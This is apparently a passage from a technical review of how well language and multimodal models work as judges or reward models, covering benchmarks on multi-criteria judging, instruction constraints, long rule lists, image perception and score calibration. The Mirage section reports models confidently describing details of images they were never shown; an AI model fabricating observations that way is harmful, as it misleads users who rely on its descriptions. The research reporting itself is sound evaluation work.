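| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.10% | 30.43% | 64.08% | 33.73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.39% | 9.41% | 36.14% | 17.28% |
| Coin-tossing | 50% | about 10% | roughly 75–80% | 25% |

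The best of the 25 models was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its pluralistic accuracy, the share of prompts on which it was right on every criterion, was 32.78% for open-ended prompts and 53.17% for reasoning prompts. Xiong and colleagues take such low figures as a sign that even the strongest models struggle to follow several criteria consistently. But the figures are mostly what we would expect from a good judge that gets roughly 20% to 30% of these difficult comparisons wrong. On open-ended prompts, o4-mini is right on 69.67% of criteria. If its errors are independent, its chance of being right on all the criteria for a prompt, which average 3.3, is 0.6967^3.3, or about 30%. The same calculation for reasoning prompts, where it is right on 80.85% of criteria, gives just under 50%. Its actual scores were slightly higher than both predictions.

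The other two measures are more informative about whether judges keep criteria apart. On open-ended prompts, all 25 models had lower trade-off sensitivity than coin-tossing would give on three criteria, where the verdict on one criterion never influences another. If o4-mini's errors on different criteria were independent, its accuracy would give a sensitivity of about 79% on a three-criterion prompt, but it achieved 65%. A general impression of which answer was better seems to have affected its verdicts, much as GPT-4V's helpfulness ratings may have influenced its faithfulness ratings in VLFeedback. On reasoning prompts, the same calculation gives 85% and o4-mini reached 83%, so it kept the criteria almost entirely apart.

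This problem was much more severe in the weaker judges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the prompted judge in *BaseReward*, chose the same answer on every criterion for nearly two-thirds of the open-ended prompts with conflicts. A more detailed list of criteria is of little use to such a judge, because its choice usually doesn't depend on which criterion it is applying.

A judge can also keep the criteria apart and still be wrong. On the reasoning prompts, GPT-4o had the highest trade-off sensitivity, 84.40%, but it identified the more factual answer only 55.17% of the time, compared with 84.21% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o changed its verdict with the criterion, as its prompt required, but often couldn't tell which answer had its facts right, which looks like a failure of comprehension. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-5 was the best judge of factuality (75.69%) but did poorly on expressiveness (58.55%), where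 GPT-4o was best (76.17%), so a developer with several criteria might do better with several judges.

### Two reasons the scores are low

The benchmark deliberately leaves out easy cases. Before the human labelling, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.7-Sonnet which answer in each pair was better overall, and discarded every pair on which all three agreed. Together with the other filters, this reduced 3,538 pairs to 707. Judges would presumably score higher on ordinary pairs. The filter also handicaps those three models, because at least one of them must have been wrong about overall quality on every remaining pair. It did not handicap o4-mini in this way, so o4-mini's small lead over GPT-4o and Claude may not mean much.

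Some of the remaining errors may come from the criteria themselves. Across nine criteria, the best accuracy among proprietary models tended to be higher where the human labellers agreed more with each other (r = 0.73). For open models, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.36), so vague criteria are a less convincing explanation for their errors.

Majority voting over repeated runs raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy from 32.78% to 37.12% on open-ended prompts and from 53.17% to 57.94% on reasoning. GPT-4o improved similarly, but other models showed no consistent gain. Voting removes random errors, so it can't help a judge that reliably prefers the same answer regardless of the criterion.

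### Judge training and the general impression

If the prompted method fails because models don't follow criteria well enough, training them as judges should help. Xiong and colleagues tested four trained judges alongside the models they were trained from. The results given here are again the open-ended ones.

| Model | Average accuracy per criterion | Right on every criterion | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched |
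|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 54.39% | 9.41% | 36.14% | 17.28% |
| R1-Reward | 55.83% | 17.73% | 45.63% | 20.36% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.74% | 18.39% | 39.32% | 17.96% |
| UnifiedReward | 55.17% | 18.06% | 16.50% | 8.38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 50.61% | 11.46% | 37.86% | 12.77% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 45.69% | 11.70% | 43.20% | 14.17% |

Training hardly changed the average accuracy of the three Qwen-based judges and lowered LLaVA-Critic's by 5 points. In *BaseReward*'s comparison, by contrast, training a prompted judge on preference pairs raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 20 points. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including the filter for hard pairs, but a judge can evidently become much better at predicting which answer people prefer overall without becoming better at judging what the prompt asks about.

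UnifiedReward, a trained judge, responds less to its prompt than its base model does. Its trade-off sensitivity was 16.50%, compared with 36.14% for the base model. This means UnifiedReward chose the same answer for every criterion on more than four-fifths of the prompts with conflicts. The gap was wider on the reasoning prompts, at 22.02% against 66.06%.

Oddly, UnifiedReward's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended prompts was almost double the base model's. This is probably because the criteria don't conflict on 93 of the 299 prompts, and on those a judge that picks the same answer for every criterion is fully right whenever that answer is the better one. UnifiedReward was fully right on 54 prompts, which it could have achieved by picking the better answer on 58% of the prompts without a conflict and failing all the rest. A developer who looked only at pluralistic accuracy would think this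 judge had become better at following criteria.

Training had one consistent benefit. All three Qwen-based judges were better than their base model at deciding which answer was better grounded in the image, although UnifiedReward's gain on open-ended prompts was tiny. R1-Reward improved from 51.70% to 60.71% on open-ended prompts and from 46.91% to 58.02% on reasoning. Xiong and colleagues blame the lack of wider gains on training with overall preferences and few kinds of judging prompt. That explanation makes sense, since rewarding a judge for predicting one overall label gives it no incentive to distinguish between criteria. Three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen base to solve visual reasoning problems became less sensitive to trade-offs when judging reasoning.

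### Checking whether an answer obeyed the user

Users often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a topic to avoid, and a policy won't learn to respect them if the judge overlooks violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges check such constraints in text. It contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some constraints come in a single message, some carry over from earlier in a conversation, and others are in a system prompt, a standing instruction that takes priority over what the user writes.

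For each instruction, the researchers took eight answers from a single model so that differences in style between models wouldn't interfere. People marked whether each answer met each constraint, except where a program could check it. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Suppose answer A is short enough and avoids the forbidden topic, B is only short enough, and C avoids the topic and uses the right format but is too long. A is better than B, but A and C have no ranking because each meets a constraint the other doesn't. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which constraints matter most. After two annotators made further checks, 9,145 rankings remained.

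Each of the 22 judges evaluated answers with a checklist, without one, or both ways. With a checklist, the judge marked each constraint as met or not, and an answer's score was the share of constraints it met. Without one, the judge compared whole answers, or a reward model scored them. The table gives F1 for recognising constraints that an answer met and constraints that it violated, then Kendall's correlation with the human rankings, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

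| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 | not reported |

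The judges' main weakness is that they miss violations. The answers met 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that approved everything would get an F1 of about 0.85 for constraints met and 0 for violations. Qwen-3-32B's 0.853 on constraints met is therefore no better than approving everything. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data, where 85.0% of the labels are "yes". Their most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 85.8% of the labels, only 0.8 points better than answering "yes" every time, although it caught some violations. Most of the judges were also more likely to mark a partly met constraint as fully met than as partly met.

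If a lenient judge approves every answer in a group during training, the policy does not learn to avoid the ones that broke the user's instructions.

Checklists helped every general model tested with and without them, most of all when the constraints were in an earlier message or a system prompt. Even with a checklist, judges had more trouble with style and social situations than with word counts and formats. They also did worse as the number of constraints grew and as the answers got better. GLM-4.6's ranking score was 0.422 when it reasoned before its verdict, 0.284 when it didn't, and 0.484 when the majority of five verdicts was used.

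Dedicated reward models did badly, with none reaching 0.2, and Wen and colleagues conclude that they generalise poorly. But their gap to the best general models partly reflects how strong those general models are. Among models with 70 billion parameters, one Llama reward model scored 0.124, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.054 when it compared answers without a checklist and 0.238 with one. This favours prompting, because a reward head that takes no judging prompt can't use a checklist.

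Wen and colleagues had 15 judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. A judge's score on IF-RewardBench predicted the quality of its picks better than its scores on older benchmarks did.

There is little comparable evidence for images and video. *WorldModelBench* (2025) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.96 between a judge's ratings and human ratings of how well 14 video generators followed their instructions. But that correlation is calculated from each generator's average rating, in which errors on single videos largely cancel out. Training uses the reward for each answer, so a judge could rank the generators almost perfectly and still give unreliable rewards.

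### Many rules in one prompt

A Princeton study by Liao and colleagues tested how many checklist items a judge can handle at once, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Six judges read 500 conversations and decided whether the assistant's reply broke any of the rules. Each judge saw all the rules together in one condition and one rule per call in the other. A reply that breaks any single rule fails the full set, so the two methods should agree.

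In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5's judgment changed with the number of rules it was given. A parent had asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant gave doses and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw that rule among all 57.

The methods disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57, depending on the judge. For 65% to 79% of the rules, again depending on the judge, the violation rate was significantly different in the full set, and almost always lower. Some of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as being concise or warm, but judges also became more lenient about preventing imminent harm.

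The judges assessed individual rules differently because other rules were present. They were not simply combining their verdicts badly, since the final verdict almost always matched their own list when they had to write a verdict on each rule first.

These rates measure inconsistency, not error, and they rise with the number of rules partly because of how inconsistency is defined. Suppose a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time. With two rules, it would wrongly find a violation in 4% of harmless replies, and with 57 independent rules, in 68%. If the judge made no such mistakes when it saw the whole set, the two methods would disagree on most harmless replies, and the whole-set verdict would be right. A judge may also be right to read a rule about conciseness less strictly when it appears next to a rule about thoroughness. But one judge missed a violation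 when the assistant told someone who had been drinking to take the wheel from a drunker driver, which no other rule excuses. Liao and colleagues also cite earlier work on rubrics in which judging each criterion separately gave better results.

They tried three remedies:

1. Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two others, so prompting alone was not a reliable fix.
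2. Training Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the whole set agree with its separate verdicts reduced inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on conversations held out from training. It changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules. If the separate verdicts were too strict, however, the judge has now learnt to be too strict everywhere.
3. Rewriting the rules, with the judge unchanged, made 17.8% of conversations consistent in one version and 21.4% in another, while 4.0% became inconsistent. Both versions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

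The success of rewriting suggests that some of the trouble lies in the rules. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of judges applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of those rules, the judges disagreed with each other in more than half of the conversations. A judge can't reliably follow an unclear instruction, and training may teach it only one of several possible readings.

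A typical image-judging rubric has perhaps five criteria, not 57, so the effect there is probably closer to the lower end of the range. Asking about each criterion separately is a reasonable precaution when the list is short, but with 57 rules and eight answers it would take 456 calls per question. Separate calls also don't fully solve the problem, because the judges in *Multi-Crit* saw one criterion at a time and still tended to choose the same answer for all of them.

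### Do instruction-following scores predict judging?

The closest evidence suggests that judging does not depend heavily on the ability measured by general tests of instruction-following. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares models' scores on standard tests with their accuracy in judging whether text is safe. Instruction-following scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on any of the tasks. Scores for general and multilingual knowledge were more closely related to accuracy, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two datasets, though there were many exceptions.

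This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, but it covers only one kind of judging, without images. A correlation can also fail to appear when all the models score about equally well on the instruction-following test, because those scores then vary too little to explain differences in the models' reliability as judges.

A positive correlation between instruction-following and judging would also be hard to interpret, because capable models tend to be good at both. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compares models' accuracy in answering questions with their accuracy in judging answers to them, and reports correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. Any ability that improves with overall capability will therefore seem to predict judging accuracy. To isolate the effect of instruction-following, a study would need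 to test whether it still predicts judging accuracy among equally capable models.

No published test of this for multimodal judges seems to exist. One way to run it is with a partial correlation, which *Do Before You Judge* (2025) applies to a related question, whether models judge better on questions they can answer themselves. Let F be a model's instruction-following score, J its judge accuracy and C its overall capability. The correlation between F and J with C held fixed is:

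r(F,J | C) = [ r(F,J) − r(F,C) × r(J,C) ] / √[ (1 − r(F,C)²) (1 − r(J,C)²) ]

Suppose F and J have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with C. The partial correlation between F and J, controlling for C, is then (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so capability would account for most of the apparent link. If the correlations with C were only 0.6, the partial correlation would be about 0.53, and the claim would have much stronger support.

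The measurements have to be independent of each other. A program should check whether the model follows instructions, such as word limits for answers about images, so that no judge is involved. The best measure of capability is how accurately the model itself answers the questions whose answers it judges. The test also needs many models. With 25, as in *Multi-Crit*, it could reliably detect only a partial correlation above about 0.55. Detecting one of 0.3 would take nearly 90 models, and more in practice because models from the same family resemble each other.

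An experiment on one model would be cheaper and more convincing. Researchers could train copies of it to different levels of instruction-following, using only text tasks that programs can check and no judging data. They would confirm that all the copies answer the benchmark's questions equally well, then use each one as a judge. If the copies that follow instructions better also prefer the right answers more often, that would directly support the claim that a judge's reliability depends on following instructions. If they only return more readable verdicts, constrained output would do the same without training. Labels for separate criteria would also show whether the copies differ in how well they apply a stated criterion but not in how often they pick the answer that people prefer overall.

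## How far it depends on seeing the image and knowing the answer

Some of a judge's errors have nothing to do with how well it follows instructions. It may misread the image, like the judge that miscounts the train's cars, or it may read a diagram correctly but be unable to solve the accompanying geometry problem. If most errors are of this kind, then poor instruction-following, the usual complaint, is not the main weakness, and developers should look for judges that read images more accurately and know more.

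### The hard pairs in VL-RewardBench

The best-known evidence for this view is from November 2024, so the models tested are old. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 multimodal models as judges on 1,250 pairs of answers: 183 to general requests, 749 that test for hallucination and 318 to reasoning problems. Each model compared each pair five times, with the answers in random order, and its majority choice counted as its verdict. The table gives the accuracy of five of the judges in per cent.

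| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

Annotators also tagged the type of error in 895 pairs. In 531, the error was about whether an object was in the image, and in 184 it was about recognition, such as misread text or a wrongly identified scene. Li and colleagues report that the judges' error rates were above 67% on these two types, compared with an average of 41.8% on the reasoning problems. They conclude that judges have more trouble with basic perception than with reasoning.

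That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the two kinds of pairs differently. For the general and hallucination questions, they had four small models judge a large pool of pairs and kept only the 3,785 that all four got wrong. Human checks then reduced these to 932. They did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. Because the perception questions were selected to be hard, a higher error rate on them is weak evidence that perception is harder for judges in general.

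For the strongest judges, the difference between the filtered pairs and the reasoning pairs mostly disappears. GPT-4o got about 36% of the 932 filtered pairs and 29.5% of the reasoning pairs wrong. It had drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs before people checked them, which may have lowered its error rate there. Gemini-1.5-Pro got 32% of the filtered pairs and 36% of the reasoning pairs wrong.

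The filter also helps explain why so many judges score far below the 50% that guessing would give. A wrong answer that misleads four small models will often mislead a fifth with similar training. Qwen2-VL-7B was itself one of the four, so its 19.1% on hallucination largely reflects how the researchers built the test. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, all 16 models scored at least 51.1%.

When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same kinds of tasks, the Gemini models got more than 95% right. This suggests that the low scores partly reflect how the pairs were chosen. But a judge would probably do worse than 95% in training, because it would have to compare several answers from one policy, and those tend to be more alike than randomly drawn pairs.

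Repeated voting had mixed effects. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that only the most capable models benefit from the extra computation. A simpler explanation is that voting reinforces whichever answer a judge tends to choose. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right about a pair on each vote, the majority of five independent votes is right only 32% of the time. Many judges will be wrong more often than right on pairs that were chosen because models get them wrong.

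Accuracy on VL-RewardBench seems to predict how useful a judge is for best-of-N selection. Li and colleagues had two small policies write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and had six judges choose among them. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the improvement at 0.946 for one policy and 0.914 for the other. With so few judges, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.914 runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. VL-RewardBench also includes reasoning pairs drawn from MMMU-Pro, so the two measurements aren't fully independent.

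Scores on VL-RewardBench have risen a good deal since 2024. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) report 81.6% overall for a further-trained version of the judge UnifiedReward and 80.8% for a judge they trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. These are among the best results of 2026, though BaseReward had already reached 82.2% in 2025. As on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, overlap with training data may inflate these scores, because the benchmark's hallucination pairs come from public datasets, including RLAIF-V. Chen and colleagues removed the overlapping questions from their training data.

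### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

GPT-4o may have chosen well on MMMU-Pro because it could solve many of the questions itself and looked for the answer that matched its own. If so, developers could pick the judge that solves the most problems. Sun and colleagues tested this idea on text problems from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH and GPQA (advanced science). Each model answered the problems and, separately, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each. The researchers then repeated the judging with the right answer in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three sources for the four models not trained as judges.

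| Model | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly | Pairs judged correctly, given the right answer | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 94.4% | 16.0% |

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on knowing the answer. Putting the right answer in the prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate from 33.3% to 5.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.0% to 17.4%. With the answer given, the judge only has to find the response that agrees with it, so the 7B model's remaining errors are failures at something close to instruction-following.

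The last column shows what Sun and colleagues call the solve-to-judge gap. It ranged from 13.9% to 37.3% across the 12 models they tested, which included trained judges. In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x). Qwen2.5-7B correctly worked out that f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2). When it judged answers to the same problem, it praised the one that gave (2, 2) and rejected the one that gave (8, 2).

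Luck in the solving test probably explains part of the gap. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and Qwen2.5-7B solved only 32%. It must have guessed many of those answers, so it had no knowledge of them to use when judging. MATH is a cleaner test because its answers are hard to guess. Having solved a MATH problem made almost no difference to how well Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers. It misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved and 33.2% of all problems.

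Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that solves each problem before comparing the answers. Half the reward was for its own solution and half for its verdict. They measured accuracy on pairs with checkable answers.

| Reward in training | Judge accuracy | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
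| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, so practice at solving doesn't by itself improve judging. The judge also has to learn to use its solution when it compares the answers. The researchers varied the reward but didn't test the solve-first prompt without training, so it's unclear how much a developer would gain from adding that instruction alone.

Chen and colleagues provide comparable evidence with images. Their test, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs of solutions in ten subtasks, built from questions in seven existing benchmarks. In most subtasks, one solution has the right answer and the other a wrong one. In others, both reach the right answer, but one contains a planted mistake in the steps leading to it. The first two columns of figures below are for pairs of short solutions, written either by the same model or by different ones.

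| Judge | Same author | Different authors | Bare right answer against explained wrong one | Planted visual mistake | All ten subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 87.2% | 23.3% | 99.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 56.8% | 67.7% | 20.6% | 96.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% | 90.3% | 50.8% |
| R1-Reward | 51.2% | 55.6% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0% | 52.5% | 4.4% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
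| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 46.3% | 47.8% | 35.5% | 53.6% | 45.7% |

The same-author column is closest to training, where all the answers come from one policy. In that column, GPT-5 was only seven points better than guessing. Most judges did better when the answers came from different models, perhaps because style hinted at which answer came from the stronger model. Chen and colleagues told general models to give their verdict without writing out any reasoning first. This is nearly the opposite of the solve-first approach and may have lowered the scores.

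Chen and colleagues built the pairs with bare correct answers from questions that every model they used to write solutions got wrong. The judges probably couldn't solve these questions either, and a judge that can't work out the answer has some reason to prefer the response that shows its working. The very low scores on these pairs therefore don't prove that judges simply prefer long explanations. LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored highest on this subtask because its choices were closest to random. Based on the published scores, the subtask has about 960 pairs, which is enough to distort the overall results. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy would be about 79%.

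The near-perfect scores for planted visual mistakes overstate how well judges read images. In one solution about a family tree, the researchers changed an affected daughter to a son but left the rest of the text alone, so the solution still called the same person female a few lines later. A judge could catch that contradiction without looking at the image.

Training on preference data did little to improve the basic skill of telling a right solution from a wrong one. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 public preference pairs, which raised its score on VL-RewardBench from 63.9% to 77.2%. On the M-JudgeBench pairs that set a right solution against a wrong one of similar length, its score rose only from 63.6% to 64.6%. Adding 13,000 pairs from a search procedure that generates short and long solutions, both right and wrong, and switching to reinforcement learning raised this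 only to 67.5%. Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B also beat all three older 7B trained judges overall, much as the untrained Gemini-3-Pro had beaten trained judges on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions.

### Judging without the image

A judge may also reach a verdict without using the image. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images but left the images out. Each model, on average, confidently described visual details, including number plates and medical findings, more than 60% of the time without pointing out that the image was missing. With extra instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

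These models also got many answers right without seeing the images. On six image and video benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of this comes from lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple-choice, but the wording of a question often reveals a lot about the answer. A small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, beat both the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on a held-out test.

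The image matters more in some subjects than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five commercial models could answer 46.1% of questions correctly without the image. The accuracy gained from seeing the image ranged from 1 to 77 points across ten domains.

A check that tells a model there is no image and asks it to guess will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it behaved as if it had seen a picture, according to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*. The Stanford researchers instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks.

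Asadi and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on judging responses, but their results matter for judges because VL-RewardBench and M-JudgeBench both take questions from MMMU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks. A judge that can work out the answer from the question alone will pick the right response without needing the image, and its accuracy will look like evidence that it reads images well.

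Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested judges directly. They had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, then changed the image or the question and had them score the same answers again. Their measure for these changes is the average of

(original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

with any rise in the score counted as zero. An answer that drops from 9 to 5 gets 4/8, or 0.5, and one that drops to 1 gets the maximum of 1. The table shows the results when the researchers replaced the image with a black one, replaced it with an unrelated image, or kept the image and replaced the question with an unrelated one.

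| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.423 | 0.760 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |

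Nearly every judge gave the lowest possible score when the answer no longer fitted the question, but many lowered their scores only slightly when it no longer fitted the image. If GPT-5.1 had scored an answer 9 out of 10, that score would typically fall to about 7.5 with a black image and 6.6 with an unrelated one. With a judge like this, a failed image upload during training could go unnoticed, and the policy would receive high rewards for descriptions that had not been checked against the image.

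The results for the black image are open to dispute, because a judge that can't check an answer doesn't need to conclude it's worthless. An unrelated image is a fairer test, since the answer then describes things that plainly aren't there. The measure also counts falls in the score but not rises, so random variation would put even a judge that ignored the image slightly above zero. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.049 may be mostly random variation.

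Reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably help. It raised Claude-Opus-4.5's result on black images from 0.539 to 0.680, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B got 0.177, about half what the ordinary version got.

Most judges do get some use out of the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the real image and with a blank one, under four conditions that varied the explanation accompanying the answer. With the blank image, judges were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, on a measure that does not depend on how strict a judge is overall.

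### Which errors better instruction-following would fix

These findings don't show why a judge approves a wrong description. It may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and not used what it saw. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate these two explanations. They took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning intact. The judge was supposed to prefer the original. When it failed, they checked whether it could answer a direct question about the image. In the miniature train example, this would mean asking a judge that had preferred the six-car description how many red cars it could see.

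| Judge | Preferred the correct answer | Wrong, and misread the image when asked | Wrong, but read the image correctly when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes the two kinds of error about equally often. Perceiving every image correctly would, by itself, raise its accuracy to at most 84%, and always using what it perceived would raise it to at most 86%. So neither kind of error alone explains all of this model's mistakes.

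The errors in the last column are the ones that better instruction-following might fix, if the prompt tells the judge to check the details. But there are probably fewer fixable errors than the column suggests. A direct question points the judge to the one detail that matters, whereas a judge comparing two long answers has to find that detail first. Some correct replies to the direct questions may also be lucky guesses. Claim-by-claim checking, as in RLAIF-V, might prevent some of these errors, because it makes the direct questions part of the judging.

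Park and colleagues instead trained their judge to rank the correct answer above one with a visual error, and that answer above one with both visual and reasoning errors. Compared with Flex-Judge, this nearly halved the errors in the last column and cut the misreadings by less than a third. We would expect roughly this result if training on judgments mainly teaches a model to use what it already sees.

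When the image was swapped for an unrelated one, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores only slightly. This is an even clearer case of a judge not using what it sees, because the model can certainly tell a train from a kitchen. It must have failed to check the answer against the picture. It was capable of marking down an answer that didn't fit, since it lowered its scores sharply when the question was swapped. Whether this counts as a failure to follow instructions depends on how explicitly the prompt demands the check, but a more careful prompt or a judge that follows instructions better could plausibly fix it.

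The opposite mistake, using an image that the judge should ignore, is easier to classify. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) describes a test in which the judge assesses a text under a guideline that says to disregard the accompanying image. The irrelevant images still made the judges' decisions less stable. Better image perception wouldn't help here, since the task requires no information from the image.

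Better instruction-following would do little for judges that don't know the answer. In *Multi-Crit*, GPT-4o kept the criteria apart but still often chose the less factual answer. In text experiments by Sun and colleagues, giving Qwen2.5-32B the right answer removed most of its errors. After that, mishandling the task accounted for errors in at most 5.5% of its verdicts, compared with at most 17.4% for the 7B model. If multimodal judges are similar, instruction-following matters most for small judges, while the bigger problem for larger ones is not knowing the right answer, on questions that have one.

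Before training starts, a developer can check which problem a judge has. The developer can run the judge on a few hundred labelled pairs with the normal prompt, then with the right answer included, then with the images swapped, and can ask it direct questions about the details it got wrong. If including the right answer improves the results a lot, the developer needs references or a more knowledgeable judge. If the scores barely change when the images are swapped, the developer should first try a prompt that makes the judge state what it sees before it reads the answers. If the judge gets the direct questions wrong, it can't see well enough for the task, and rewording its criteria won't help.

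## Whether judges can score as well as rank

A judge that knows the right answer still has to express its opinion as a score or a ranking, and developers use the two differently. Best-of-N and group-relative training compare answers to the same question, so best-of-N needs only the order of those answers, while training also needs the spacing between them. Filtering by a threshold requires scores that are comparable across questions. If a developer keeps every answer that scores at least 4 out of 5, a 4 for a chart answer has to mean the same as a 4 for a photo caption.

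For example, of the four answers to the rainfall question, A and B are correct, C misreads the amount and D has the wrong year. The table starts from the judge's expected scores and shows what would happen if the judge had one of three faults.

| Fault | Scores (A, B, C, D) | Advantages | Kept at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4, 3.9, 3.6, 2.1 | 1.05, 0.47, 0.12, −1.63 | A |
| Adds 0.6 to every answer | 5.0, 4.5, 4.2, 2.7 | 1.05, 0.47, 0.12, −1.63 | A, B, C |
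| Halves every score's distance from 3 | 3.7, 3.45, 3.3, 2.55 | 1.05, 0.47, 0.12, −1.63 | None |
| Adds 0.6 to C because it is long | 4.4, 3.9, 4.2, 2.1 | 0.82, 0.27, 0.60, −1.70 | A, C |

A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, or squeezes its scores into a narrower range, ruins the filter but leaves training unchanged, because the software subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's spread. This doesn't remove the length bonus, because only C gets it. With the bonus, C's advantage is more than twice B's, although B is correct and C isn't.

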